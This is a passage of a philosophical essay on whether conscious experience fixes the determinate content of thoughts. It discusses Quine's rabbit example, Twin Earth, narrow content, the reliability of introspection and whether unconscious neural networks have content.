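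Pitt could fairly reply that a guaranteed match is not yet knowledge. The person who copies out the English sentence writes something true without knowing what it means, whereas the walker can tell which thought she is having. She can tell it from a thought about a hare or the weather, but Quine's rival interpretations preserve those differences. He questioned whether anything makes her thought one about a rabbit rather than a rabbit stage, and she can identify the thought only by using the concept whose content is in doubt.

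The first premise of Pitt's argument can therefore mean two things. If it means that people can normally report their present thoughts correctly and without inference, it is very plausible, but it would be true even if those thoughts were indeterminate. If it means that the walker knows her thought to be about rabbits and not about any of Quine's alternatives, it implies that the thought has determinate content. But nobody who doubts that thoughts have determinate content will accept the premise on this reading, because she can know which content her thought has only if there is a fact about which content it has. Self-knowledge in this sense presupposes premise 1 of the argument from determinate content, so it cannot support that premise.

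## Content fixed from within and content that depends on the world

The walker can tell that she is thinking of a rabbit, but she cannot tell by introspection whether the animals she has always called rabbits are rabbits or perfect lookalikes. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam used a similar case to argue that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings.

### Twin Earth and the brain in a vat

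Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Suppose a woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth both said "Water is wet" that year. Putnam held that the first was talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ, although nothing in their heads was different. Other philosophers extended the conclusion from words to thoughts. The example has a small flaw that the lookalike rabbits avoid. Human bodies are mostly H₂O, so an exact duplicate would have to contain it too.

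In the more extreme case of a brain in a vat, a computer gives an isolated brain the same stimulation that a normal person's brain receives while she lies on a beach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, intuitively, the brain and the person have matching beliefs, though hers are true and the brain's are false. Robert Wilson has objected that this intuition depends on a theory that critics of phenomenal intentionality are likely to reject.

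Most defenders think that the duplicates in both examples have exactly the same experiences, because experience is intrinsic. Horgan and Tienson, quoted in Pautz's *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, call this "self-evident to reflective introspection". But the walker can learn from introspection only what her experience is like, not what it would have been like in different surroundings. Dreams are better evidence, since they show that a brain can produce vivid experiences of things that are not there.

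Pautz describes opposing theories on which colours and sounds are physical properties of things outside us, and we are conscious of them only if our senses detect them. On these theories, a brain that had always been in a vat might have no experience of colour. A defender of the argument could accept such a theory and say that experience fixes wide content. But experience would then depend on the same physical links to the environment that, according to premise 2, do not fix content.

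### Rabbits and their lookalikes

If experience is intrinsic, it cannot by itself make the walker's thought a thought about rabbits, since her twin on the lookalikes' planet has the same experience. What the thought is about also depends on which species lives near her. This is a problem for an argument usually illustrated with "Lo, a rabbit". Premise 2 is therefore plausible only for narrow content, the content she shares with her twin.

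The example combines two questions. One is whether the walker is thinking about a whole animal, its undetached parts or a stage of its life, and the other is which kind of animal she is thinking about. Her twin's thought differs from hers only in the kind of animal, so the answer to the first question might still be fixed from within. Kripke's example is safer, because there is no obvious Twin Earth for addition. Loar holds that the reference of logical concepts, and presumably mathematical ones, does not depend on the thinker's surroundings. Anything that plays the role of "and" in someone's thinking means *and*, wherever that person lives.

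It is less clear that the whole-or-part question has a narrow answer, because it involves concepts such as *physical object* and *part*. Loar thinks that the concept of a physical object and spatial concepts such as *between* are wide. We understand *between* partly by pointing, in sight or touch, to relations "of that sort", and what we point to depends on what we are actually seeing or touching. So a brain in a vat conceives of space the same way we do, but its thoughts do not refer to spatial relations.

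Horgan, Tienson and Graham (2004) allow narrow content to include more. They say that we can state narrow truth conditions using logical words, some first-person words such as "I", and words for properties that a person can think about independently of her surroundings. If *part* and *lasts* belong to this vocabulary, the walker and her twin can share the thought that a whole, lasting animal is nearby.

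### The two-step account

Loar and Horgan, Tienson and Graham all explain reference in two steps. Experience fixes a narrow content, which, together with the thinker's surroundings, fixes what the thought is about.

Loar illustrates the first step with lemons. Someone shows you a series of lemons that look exactly alike, and you think "that's yellow" about each. You then learn that some of them were hallucinations. Even so, all your thoughts seemed to pick out an object in the same way. Loar extends this from single objects to kinds. A person may recognise a certain sort of elm without knowing its name, and wonder whether there are trees of that kind in Philadelphia. If the trees that looked that way had belonged to a different species, she could have had the same concept, and it would have picked out that species instead.

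In Horgan and Tienson's example of the second step, you and your twin have exactly the same experience when you think about a man called Bill Clinton. Whether your thought is true depends on facts about our Clinton, while whether your twin's is true depends on facts about the Clinton on Twin Earth. On their view, each thought has narrow truth conditions that you and your twin share, and wide truth conditions that differ between you.

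### Which relation to the world counts

The second step can work only if something settles which relation to the surroundings counts. Suppose the walker and her twin each learned the word "rabbit" from animals in nearby fields. At least four relations could give the word its reference:

| What "rabbit" applies to | In the walker's case | In her twin's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals of the same species as those she learned from | Rabbits | Lookalikes |
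| Animals of the same biological family as those | Rabbits and hares | Lookalikes and their near relatives |
| Anything that looks and behaves like those | Rabbits and lookalikes | Rabbits and lookalikes |
| Brief stages of animals of that species | Rabbit stages | Lookalike stages |

Each woman stands in all four relations to things around her, so her surroundings alone do not settle which relation determines what her concept refers to. Loar argues that her own mind settles it. If the walker would let zoologists correct her use of "rabbit", she defers to other people, and her concept refers to whatever they use the word for. If she would not, it may refer instead to the kind she has learned to recognise. Her twin's mind works the same way, so the same rule applies on both planets, but their concepts refer to different animals.

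This helps us choose between the four relations, but mostly without appealing to what thinking is like. The walker refuses to call a hare a rabbit, which rules out the biological family. She would call a lookalike brought to Earth a rabbit, but she might take this back once a zoologist had examined it. Lewis's idea of naturalness also favours a species over a collection of animals that merely look alike. But neither her dispositions nor naturalness clearly rules out rabbit stages, as we saw. If anything about her experience rules them out, it must do so at the first step, by presenting the animal as something that lasts.

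Horgan, Tienson and Graham can say that consciousness settles whether the walker is thinking about a rabbit or rabbit stages, if *lasts* belongs to their narrow vocabulary. Loar cannot say this so easily, because his first step provides a way of conceiving things, and all reference to things outside the mind comes from the second. The walker conceives of the rabbit as a lasting object, but her concept of a lasting object also gets its reference from relations to the world, and those relations connect her equally well with rabbits and with rabbit stages. So on Loar's version, Quine's puzzle about reference arises again at the second step, almost unchanged.

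Farkas (2008), in *Phenomenal Intentionality without Compromise*, argues that experience determines whether a causal chain or a fitting description fixes a term's reference. She asks us to imagine that Kripke, who argued that names do not work like descriptions, has a duplicate who is a brain in a vat. The duplicate would reach the same conclusions about names. He might be wrong about everything outside him, so he could rely only on how things seemed to him. Farkas concludes that using a name must feel different from using a description, and that this difference determines which of the two relations fixes the reference.

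But the duplicate also has a brain just like Kripke's, so he reacts as Kripke does to every imaginary case. He could reach the same conclusions from those reactions even if using a name felt no different from using a description. Experience is also not always a clear guide. Loar found that philosophers disagreed much more about whether *cause* and *physical object* are narrow than about whether *water* is.

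### Doing without wide content

Farkas accepts that what a thought refers to depends on the world, but denies that this gives the thought a second, wide content. The thought that the inventor of bifocals was a man is true because Benjamin Franklin invented them. If his wife Deborah had invented them, the same thought would have been about her, and false. Hardly anyone concludes that its content would have been different. Farkas says the same about the Clinton case. The walker's thought and her twin's have the same content, and a causal chain outside that content links the name to a different man in each case.

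Her account has the advantage that ordinary sentences express narrow content perfectly well. On Horgan, Tienson and Graham's account, we can often state the narrow content of a thought about Clinton only roughly, and they accept that there may be no short way to put it.

Farkas has to give up the idea that a content has the same truth value in a given world whoever thinks it. Suppose that rabbits eat clover and the lookalikes never do. The walker and her twin both think "Rabbits eat clover", and this single content is true for the walker and false for her twin. Farkas compares it to "Chiara is tall", which may be true by Hungarian standards and false by Dutch ones without changing its content. This position is coherent, but it does not make Quine's puzzle any easier. We still have to explain what makes the walker's thought refer to rabbits and not to rabbit stages, whether or not we count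 reference as part of content.

Pitt thinks that giving a belief two contents has absurd results. In his example, Paul believes that some of the creatures people call cats are really giant salamanders. He sees one next door and mutters that the cat is stalking crickets. His aunt Lydia hears him and reports that he believes a cat is stalking crickets. Pitt argues that if her report is literally true, a single belief of Paul's represents the creature as both a mammal and an amphibian. Loar could reply that the wide content specifies only which animals the belief is about, not how Paul thinks of them. Farkas gives the example of Oedipus, who had many thoughts about his mother without thinking of her as his mother.

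Pitt also replies to Burge, who argued that other people's use of a word can affect what someone believes. Burge imagined a patient who says the arthritis has spread to his thigh, not knowing that only joints can have arthritis. It is natural to report that he believes he has arthritis in his thigh. In a community that used "arthritis" more broadly, he would have had a different belief, even though everything inside him was the same. Pitt answers that a natural report need not be literally true. He imagines a woman who says you can judge a diamond by how many faucets it has. We might well say she believes this, but she is really thinking of facets. This is a good reply to Burge's example, but it does not affect the case of the walker and her twin, because neither of them is misusing a word.

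His argument from hallucination applies more widely. Suppose you hallucinate a baboon wearing a party hat, and when you blink, a real baboon that looks exactly like it appears in the same place. In Pitt's view, your experience has the same content as before but is now accurate. This is persuasive, but it shows only that the content does not depend on what is there at the moment. Someone who accepts wide content can say that the content depends on the history of baboons and of your dealings with them, which did not change when you blinked.

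Pitt holds that a concept applies to whatever has the property it describes, which creates a problem for kinds. If the walker and her twin have exactly the same concept, it seems to follow that it applies to the same animals, so the walker would be right to call a visiting lookalike a rabbit. Putnam's followers find this very hard to accept. For names, Pitt adopts metalinguistic descriptivism, on which "Clinton" means roughly "the bearer of the name 'Clinton'". The twins can share that content even though who bears the name depends on where they live.

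### Challenges to narrow content

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018), in *Narrow content*, attack the whole idea of narrow content. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, sum up their conclusion as the claim that every version of internalism is either false or "pointless". In one of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's examples, Juhani is hungry and believes that Juhani is hungry. His duplicate in a far-off land is also hungry but does not believe that Juhani is. So the contents we normally report are not all narrow. This counts against the view that all content is narrow, but not against Horgan and Tienson, who also accept wide content.

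In *The nature of content*, Sawyer (2020) objects that the book does not separate indexical thoughts, such as "I am hungry", from other thoughts. She thinks many of its arguments are therefore irrelevant to whether content is narrow. Farkas can also say that the two men share one content, which is true or false relative to the person who thinks it.

That answer does not work for the book's central example, Mirror Man. In *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, Jerzak (2020) calls this example a formidable obstacle for internalists. Mirror Man is perfectly symmetrical and has two exactly similar thoughts at once, one of which can be true while the other is false. If the two thoughts share a narrow content, that content cannot be true for one person and false for another, because there is only one person. Farkas could instead judge each thought by its own causal history, but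 then a content would be true or false only relative to a single episode of thinking. That is even further from the ordinary idea of a content as something two people can both believe.

Clutton and Sandgren, in *A New Puzzle for Phenomenal Intentionality*, raise a problem about how thoughts can be about the same thing when that thing does not exist. In the nineteenth century, several astronomers looked for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. One might have pictured a dark dot crossing the Sun and another might have thought only about Mercury's orbit, yet they were looking for the same planet. An astronomer on Twin Earth whose experience was exactly like one of theirs would seem to have been looking for a different planet, near his own sun. So having the same experience seems neither necessary nor sufficient for thinking about the same thing. A defender of the two-step account can point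 out that all the astronomers on Earth had heard of the same proposal, directly or indirectly. But this explanation relies on a chain of communication rather than on experience, and Clutton and Sandgren think the theory needs to develop distinctively phenomenal resources to solve the puzzle itself.

There is also some doubt about what kind of content experience could determine. Laasik (2019), in *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content*, complains that Horgan and Tienson never make this clear. They argue that two people with the same experience of a crooked picture would check it in the same ways, for instance with a level, so their experiences must be accurate under the same conditions. But they also deny that accuracy consists in passing such checks. Laasik points out that the two people could then make the same checks even if their experiences were accurate under different conditions.

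He proposes that experience determines something more modest, which he calls fulfilment conditions, following Edmund Husserl. These concern what it would take for someone to perceive a thing more fully, as when the walker goes round the rabbit and sees its other side. The lookalike would fulfil her expectations equally well, so this content is narrow. It also gives some reason to exclude a single momentary stage, which would be gone before she reached the other side. But undetached rabbit parts and a series of stages would look the same as the rabbit from every angle, so fulfilment conditions do not settle whether she is thinking about the rabbit, its parts or the series.

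## Whether determinate content is a fact or an illusion of introspection

Consciousness can fix what people's thoughts are about only if those thoughts have determinate contents. Premise 1 of the argument from determinate content is that they generally do, and the argument's defenders mostly rely on our conviction that this is so. Pautz quotes Horgan and Graham as holding that determinacy "is just obvious". Pitt thinks that our introspective knowledge of our thoughts is more secure than any commitment to explaining the mind in physical terms. The conviction needs to be strong because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone who finds physicalism well supported will resist the combination of premises 1 and 2.

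Determinacy is more obvious against some alternatives than others. The walker can be sure that she is thinking about a rabbit and not about tomorrow's weather. But the argument works only if she is also thinking about a rabbit and not about a connected series of rabbit stages, an alternative she has probably never considered.

### Searle's appeal to the first person

Searle's 1987 paper turns the conviction into an argument against Quine:

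1. If meaning consists only in dispositions to make sounds in response to stimulation, nothing makes it the case that a speaker means rabbit and not rabbit stage.
2. This applies to our own words as much as to a foreigner's.
3. But each of us knows from our own case that there is a difference between meaning one and meaning the other.
4. So meaning does not consist only in such dispositions.

Quine accepted the first two steps, writing that "radical translation begins at home". Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority* explains why he had to. If the linguist's own words had determinate meanings, so would the foreigner's, and the linguist would merely lack evidence about what the foreigner's words meant. Quine also described how to produce the rival translations within English. A speaker translates an English sentence into the foreign language with one manual and back into English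 with another. "There's a rabbit" might then come out as "There's an undetached rabbit part".

Other philosophers share Searle's reaction. Simon Blackburn wrote in 1984 that indeterminacy might trouble an outsider who looks only at the physical facts about him, but that he himself knows what he means when he says that rabbits are good to eat. McGinn argues in *Determinacy of Translation* that indeterminacy is even less credible for minds than for physics, because we have a first-person perspective on minds.

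In a reply that Pagin (1995) quotes, Quine agrees that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism but denies that this refutes behaviourism. He says psychologists can choose whether to be behaviourists but linguists cannot, because we all learn language by observing what other people do and having them correct our attempts. This defence is weak because it shows only that the evidence a child gets is public. The child may also bring something to that evidence, such as a brain that tends to single out whole animals.

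Searle's conclusion is also limited. If his argument is sound, meaning depends on more than facts about behaviour. A physicalist who thinks that the brain or Lewis's naturalness also matters can accept every step.

### Taking one's own language at face value

Quine had a better answer in "Ontological Relativity", the lecture that the phrase about translation at home comes from. He said that we stop the regress of questions about reference by accepting our mother tongue and taking its words at face value. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why this is not an evasion. For Quine, to say that Smith's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits is to say that a successful translation manual pairs Smith's word with our word "rabbit". If another equally successful manual pairs it with "cabbage", it makes no sense to ask whether Smith really refers to rabbits or cabbages. Quine thus rejected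 the natural view that reference is like fatherhood, a relation that holds between two things whether or not anyone knows about it.

Speakers can use their own words without translating them. "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is as trivial as "'London' refers to London", and Quine can agree that the walker is right to be certain of it.

Searle objected that Quine could not consistently hold that only behaviour matters and also appeal to taking words at face value. If only behaviour matters, he wrote, "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy", and taking words at face value suggests differences that do not exist. Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, replies that taking words at face value was never meant to add anything to behaviour. When someone asks what a word means, we offer other words or point to something until the conversation can continue. Gregory thinks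 that when Searle looks inward, he finds his own readiness to go on using familiar words in the usual way.

Searle also argued that if Quine's thesis were true, we could not understand it, because we would hear no difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage". But indeterminacy does not make the two expressions mean the same. When the names round the table shifted one place to the left, "Ann" and "Ben" still referred to different people, as they would under any permutation. The walker can therefore know that thinking "rabbit" differs from thinking "rabbit stage", even if nothing settles what each thought is about. Searle's third step is true if it means that she can tell the two thoughts apart. To refute Quine, Searle needs her to know what each thought is about, and all she can say about this is that thinking "rabbit" is thinking about rabbits.

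A more extreme indeterminacy would be harder to believe. Gregory imagines two linguists who use different translation manuals to talk with the same villager for an evening. One thinks they discussed the villager's religion, and the other thinks they discussed particle physics. If a philosopher told us it was unsettled whether our own thoughts were about religion or physics, most of us would trust introspection instead. But nobody has produced a pair of manuals like this, and Quine's rabbit example doesn't show that one exists.

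George finds a different weakness in Quine's position. Quine tests translation manuals by what speakers are disposed to assent to, and he insists that assent must be publicly observable, so he cannot define it as inner agreement. He once suggested identifying it with activity in the motor muscles, which we can almost never observe in conversation. If Quine cannot define assent without mentioning the mind, his argument for indeterminacy is in doubt, although this would not show that thoughts are determinate.

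### One content, several contents or none

Someone can reject premise 1 without denying that people think about things. Daniel Dennett does so in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), using the example of a drinks machine. The machine, built in the United States, goes into a state, Q, whenever someone inserts a quarter. Its owner then moves it to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, sets off the same state. At first we might say the machine mistakes these coins for quarters. If the new owner chose it because it accepts them, we would eventually say that Q detects quarter-balboas. The machine's insides have not changed, and there may have been no exact moment when the meaning of Q changed.

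Dennett thinks that people are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the engineer. In his view, if two interpretations of a person are equally good by every relevant standard, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. He still thinks people have beliefs, because interpreting them that way reveals real patterns in what they do. He also expects ties to be rare. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he presents a small crossword that he designed to have two complete solutions. It was difficult to construct, and a much larger one would be harder still, but it shows that many clues don't guarantee a single right answer.

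Hartry Field explained how words could have truth conditions without having a single reference. His example in "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973) is Newton's word "mass". Modern physicists distinguish a body's proper mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which does. If a body with a proper mass of 4 kilograms moves past us at 60 per cent of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 4 ÷ √(1 − 0.6²) = 5 kilograms. Newton did not know of this distinction, and Field argued that no fact about him settles which quantity he meant. He said that Newton's word partially denoted both. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither:

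| Sentence | "Mass" as relativistic mass | "Mass" as proper mass | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | True | False | Neither true nor false |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | False | True | Neither true nor false |
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | True |

In a 1974 paper, Field applied the idea to Quine's rabbit example. If "rabbit" partially applies to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts and to rabbit stages, "There's a rabbit in the field" is true on every reading. Sentences about identity also keep their truth values, as they did on the linguist's three manuals. The walker's thought then has a truth condition, although none of its parts refers to a single thing.

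Alex Rosenberg goes much further in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), arguing that thoughts are not about anything, because one clump of matter, such as a group of neurons, cannot be about another, such as Paris. He argues that introspection creates an illusion of aboutness from neural circuits that are not about anything, much as a film creates an illusion of motion from still pictures. Elsewhere he argues that natural selection is the best physical candidate for giving brain states their contents, but that it cannot give them unique ones. It doesn't follow that brain states have no content. Newton's use of "mass" did not single out one quantity, yet he was still right that the Sun has more mass than the Earth.

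Opponents of the argument from determinate content therefore have better options than they seem to. Someone who denies that thoughts have determinate content can still believe that people think about rabbits and that many of their thoughts are true.

### Whether the denial defeats itself

One objection to the claim that no thought or sentence has content is that the claim itself would then have none. Paul Churchland answered this sort of objection in 1981 by imagining a defender of vitalism, the theory that a spirit keeps living things alive. The vitalist says that anyone who denies the theory must lack this spirit and so be dead, which means we need not listen to them. This is a bad argument because it assumes that vitalism is true. The objection to denying content might similarly assume the account of meaning that its opponent rejects.

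Boghossian offered a more careful argument in "The Status of Content" (1990). Suppose every sentence attributing content is false, including "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", read as stating what "Snow is white" means. A false sentence has a truth condition that the world fails to meet, so sentences attributing content must have truth conditions. But having a truth condition is a kind of content, so some attributions of content must be true, which contradicts the supposition. Boghossian argued that it doesn't help to say that such sentences state no facts and are neither true nor false, because explaining this also requires a notion of truth that the view rules out.

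Critics such as Michael Devitt replied that this argument also assumes a theory of truth that eliminativists need not accept. Eliminativists could try to explain what is wrong with talk of content without mentioning truth conditions, though it is hard to see how Rosenberg could do this. He says that his book rearranges its readers' neural circuits, replacing inaccurate information with accurate, rather than making statements about the world. Unless he can explain accuracy without aboutness, his account relies on the aboutness he denies.

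None of this counts against Dennett or Field, because they agree that sentences have truth conditions and so can say that their own claims are true. Boghossian's argument is a good reason to reject the claim that there is no content at all, but it doesn't show that each thought has a single content, as premise 1 requires.

### Duplicates who would insist just as firmly

Pautz's main reply to Horgan and Graham uses their own theory. It concerns the imaginary people who, like one version of Elmer, lack the experience of thinking but are otherwise just like us. Among them are duplicates of Horgan and Graham, who write the same papers. The argument runs as follows:

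1. The duplicates call it obvious that thoughts generally have determinate contents, as firmly as the originals do.
2. According to the originals, only cognitive phenomenology makes thoughts generally determinate.
3. The duplicates have no cognitive phenomenology, so on this theory their thoughts are not generally determinate.
4. So the duplicates are wrong about their own thoughts, even though they have introspected as carefully as the originals.

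Pautz concludes that, by the originals' own lights, introspection is highly fallible on this question.

Horgan and Graham could reply that a being with no consciousness might also say "I am in pain", and that this gives us no reason to doubt our own pains, because we have the pain as evidence and the imaginary being does not. In the same way, they might say that they experience determinate thinking and their duplicates do not. This is a fair reply, since an error in an imaginary community doesn't show that we are making the same error. But it works only if the experience of thinking is about as evident as pain. Many philosophers have looked for the experience of thinking, failed to find it and concluded that there is none, which people do not do with pain. The duplicates also differ from the being with no consciousness, because they have inner speech, images and feelings of confidence.

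Some of what the duplicates say about their thoughts may even be true. If a duplicate of the walker says "I'm thinking of a rabbit and not of its parts", her statement is true on every interpretation that treats her words consistently, for the reason given in the discussion of Burge and Davidson on self-knowledge. Only the philosophical claim that the facts determine a single interpretation would be false. So people with indeterminate thoughts could rightly have the same everyday certainty that we have. This weakens the appeal to obviousness more than Pautz's conclusion does, because it explains the certainty without assuming that anyone is mistaken.

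Pautz's argument does not refute premise 1. On a view like Lewis's, physical facts fix what people think, so the duplicates' thoughts would be as determinate as ours, and the duplicates would be right to call them determinate. The argument is a problem only for people who claim to know by introspection that their thoughts are determinate and hold that nothing but a disputed kind of experience could make them so.

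### What studies of introspection show

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Perplexities of Consciousness* (2011) that people are often wrong about their own experience, even in favourable conditions. For example, Americans in the 1950s mostly said they dreamed in black and white, while people before and since have mostly reported colour. He doubts that dreams changed with the cinema, and suspects that people were mistaken about their own dreams. Pitt replies that introspection can be reliable without being infallible. People also make mistakes about mathematics, even though its truths are necessary, and careful work corrects many of those mistakes. This is a reasonable defence of introspection as a method, but it gives less support to the claim that determinacy is obvious. If careful introspection is difficult and expectations can distort it, we cannot settle a disputed question just by reporting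 that the answer seems obvious.

Russell Hurlburt has tried to improve the method with experience sampling, in which a beeper goes off at random moments and participants note what was in their experience just before it sounded. An interviewer questions them about it within a day. In a 2008 study of 30 students, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found that about a fifth of the samples contained what they call unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought without words or images. In one of Hurlburt's examples, a woman wonders whether her friend will be driving his car or his truck, without saying anything to herself or picturing either vehicle.

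If these reports are accurate, they support premise 1 for ordinary alternatives. The woman knew without inner speech that she was wondering about a car and a truck, not about lunch. The reports don't show that she was thinking of a truck rather than undetached truck parts, since she would describe the thought in the same words either way. Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt about one woman's samples, still doubted that the interviews remove people's preconceptions.

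Most experiments on mistaken self-reports do not test whether people are wrong about the content of their thoughts. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. They were wrong about what caused their judgement, but right that it was about stockings.

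Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the switches, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. These people had lost track of their choice and invented reasons for it, but someone who says she likes the earrings still knows she is talking about earrings.

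A later study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) is closer to the question. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, then secretly reversed two of the statements, for instance by changing "forbidden" to "permitted". When the participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. This is evidence that people can be wrong about what they believe, or that they had no settled opinion. But the participants had to understand a reversed statement to defend it, so the study isn't evidence that the contents of their thoughts were unsettled.

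No experiment of this kind could show whether subjects are thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. The experimenters would have to interpret whatever the subjects said, and each of Quine's interpretations would fit the answers equally well.

### Settled perceptions and unsettled theories

Pautz mentions a compromise on which beliefs closely connected to sensory experience, such as the belief that something round is there, have determinate contents, while beliefs about electrons or arithmetic are radically indeterminate. This would explain why determinacy seems obvious, since we tend to think of simple perceptual examples. But even White's account of perception does not distinguish the rabbit from a series of rabbit stages, so on this compromise the walker's belief could be either determinate or indeterminate.

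The line may also be in the wrong place. If perceptual beliefs are determinate, and so are words such as "cause" and "every", someone could use them to explain "electron" as a name for whatever causes certain tracks and flashes, and beliefs about electrons would then be determinate too. They would be indeterminate only if words such as "cause" were, and we also use these words to talk about things we can see. Strawson would reject the compromise for arithmetic, since he thinks experience alone settles that a thought is about the number two.

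Leaving some arithmetic unsettled would do little harm in practice. Suppose there is no fact about whether the woman in Kripke's puzzle means plus or a function that differs from it only for numbers nobody can use. By Field's rule, "68 + 57 = 125" is still true, because plus and all such functions give 125. Some sums that nobody could write down would have no settled answer. Many mathematicians would find this hard to accept, but introspection gives them little reason to reject it, since nobody has ever thought of those sums.

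The compromise would do more harm to the argument from determinate content. Only the thoughts closest to the senses would still have determinate contents, and those are the contents that sensory experience could most plausibly fix by itself. Premise 3, that only cognitive phenomenology could fix determinate contents, would lose its best example, arithmetic.

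## Whether networks without consciousness have indeterminate content

A pocket calculator displays 125 when someone keys in 68 + 57, because engineers designed its circuits to add. An artificial neural network can also learn to add, but nobody writes its rules. It contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes them little by little until most of its answers are right. Researchers can read every weight and repeat every calculation. But if only experience can settle what a state is about, they could know all this and still find no fact about what the network represents. The reasoning runs:

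1. Only conscious experience can make it the case that a state has one content and not another.
2. This network has no conscious experience.
3. So nothing makes it the case that the network's states have one content and not another.

Step 1 is more general than the argument from determinate content, which was about people. It rests on that argument's claim that physical facts do not fix content. If physical facts fail to fix what people think because they never fix any content, they also fail to fix the content of a network without experience, and there are no other facts about the network that could fix it. Pautz can accept this, although he thinks that sensory experience fixes content in people. Lewis would reject it, and so would a primitivist, who can hold that a network has content as a basic fact.

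The argument also depends on whose experience can fix content. The word "rabbit" in a field guide has no experiences, but it applies to rabbits because people write and read it. If step 1 allows content to come from somebody else's experience, step 3 does not follow, because people build networks, choose their training data and read their outputs. To reach step 3, the argument needs the further claim that a state can get its content only from the experience of whatever has the state.

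Nobody can check step 2, the claim that the network is not conscious, because there is no agreed theory of which physical systems are conscious. The claim is very plausible for a tiny network and more controversial for the largest language models. But the argument only requires that the network lack the kind of experience that fixes content. If a network had a faint feeling of warmth whenever it ran, for example, that feeling would not settle whether it was adding.

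### Indeterminate, absent and derived content

Suppose a network without experience produces the numeral 125 in answer to 68 + 57. There are at least three views of what this answer represents:

| Verdict | What it implies about the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Indeterminate content | It represents the result of some function, but no fact settles whether this is addition or a function that departs from addition for enormous numbers |
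| No content | It represents a number no more than a crack in dry mud that happens to look like "125" |
| Derived content | It represents the sum, but only because of its relation to people who mean addition |

The inference from indeterminate content to no content requires the premise that anything with content has exactly one content. Field's account of Newton's "mass" is a reason to doubt this premise, because on that account a word can have two candidate meanings and still occur in true sentences. The inference is stronger if every subject is a candidate, including chess and the weather, because the readings would then have nothing in common, and it is hard to see how such content would differ from no content.

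### What theories of unconscious thought imply

Philosophers who think content comes from consciousness have had to explain how people still have beliefs while they sleep, and their explanations also apply to networks.

Pitt takes the strictest view. He says a state has "as-if" content when it merely behaves as though it had content, and that this is no more a way of having content than having as-if colour is a way of having colour. If a program takes in encodings of "if p, then q" and "p" and produces an encoding of "q", we can recognise the output as a logical consequence, but Pitt denies that the program infers anything, because an inference leads from one contentful state to another. He allows that unconscious states may carry information and so have intentionality in some sense, though he thinks their content is either indeterminate or not something anyone could think or judge. He also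 holds that language itself has no meaning and only our experience of it does, so on his view a sentence printed by a network has no less meaning than one in a dictionary.

Strawson thinks that only beings with experience can have states with content, including some unconscious states, so a network without experience has none. In 2010 he suggested that an unconscious state has determinate content only if conscious thought was involved in the interactions that produced the person's dispositions. If we applied this test to things that aren't conscious, some networks might pass, because conscious people wrote the text that shaped their weights. Pitt objects that a conscious cause cannot give a state content unless it gives the state some intrinsic property, and that consciousness would then not be essential to content.

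Searle distinguishes a thirsty person from a lawn that we call thirsty because it needs water, and from a French sentence that means "I am very thirsty". The person's thirst has content of its own, the lawn's has only as-if content, and the sentence's content is real but derived from speakers of French. Searle holds that a state has content of its own only if it could become conscious, so a network that could never be conscious would be like the lawn or the sentence. But when he attributes content to an unconscious brain state, he says he is describing its power to cause a conscious thought. A calculator's display can also cause a conscious thought of 125 in anyone who reads it. Searle therefore has to require that the thought occur in the creature that has the state, and explain why this makes a difference to the state.

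Kriegel's account most readily allows networks to have content. In his 2011 paper on unconscious content, he proposes that an unconscious state has a certain content if, under the right conditions, an ideal interpreter would consciously interpret it as having that content. No one has to actually interpret the state, and the definition applies to any unconscious item. Pitt replies that there are many possible interpreters and conditions, so either a state would have endlessly many contents or there would be no fact about which content was correct.

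Kriegel's account faces a further problem. Suppose the ideal interpreter knows every physical fact about a network and decides that its state means plus rather than quus. If she has a good reason, such as the greater simplicity of plus, that reason could fix the content without her, as Lewis thought. If she has no reason, another ideal interpreter could decide on quus. Kriegel could say that the reason fixes which content the state has, while the interpreter's consciousness explains why it has any content at all. But he would then accept that something other than experience can determine whether the state means plus or quus.

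Horgan and Graham consider treating a person's conscious states as anchor points, so that an unconscious state has whatever content makes sense of its connections with them. A network without experience has no anchor points of its own, and it lacks the experiential evidence that Pautz's theory relies on. If we treated its inputs as its evidence instead, we would need to know what those strings of numbers represented before we could say what they were evidence for.

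### Kripke and Ross on machines

Kripke had already considered machines in his discussion of dispositions, where he distinguished a machine from its program. If a program is a list of instructions, having the same program as an adding machine does not establish that someone means addition, because the sceptic can reinterpret the instructions as he reinterpreted "count". If a program is instead an abstract mathematical object, it does settle every sum, but we then have to explain what makes it true that a particular piece of metal runs that program and not one for quus. Kripke's answer, as with calculators, was the designer's intentions.

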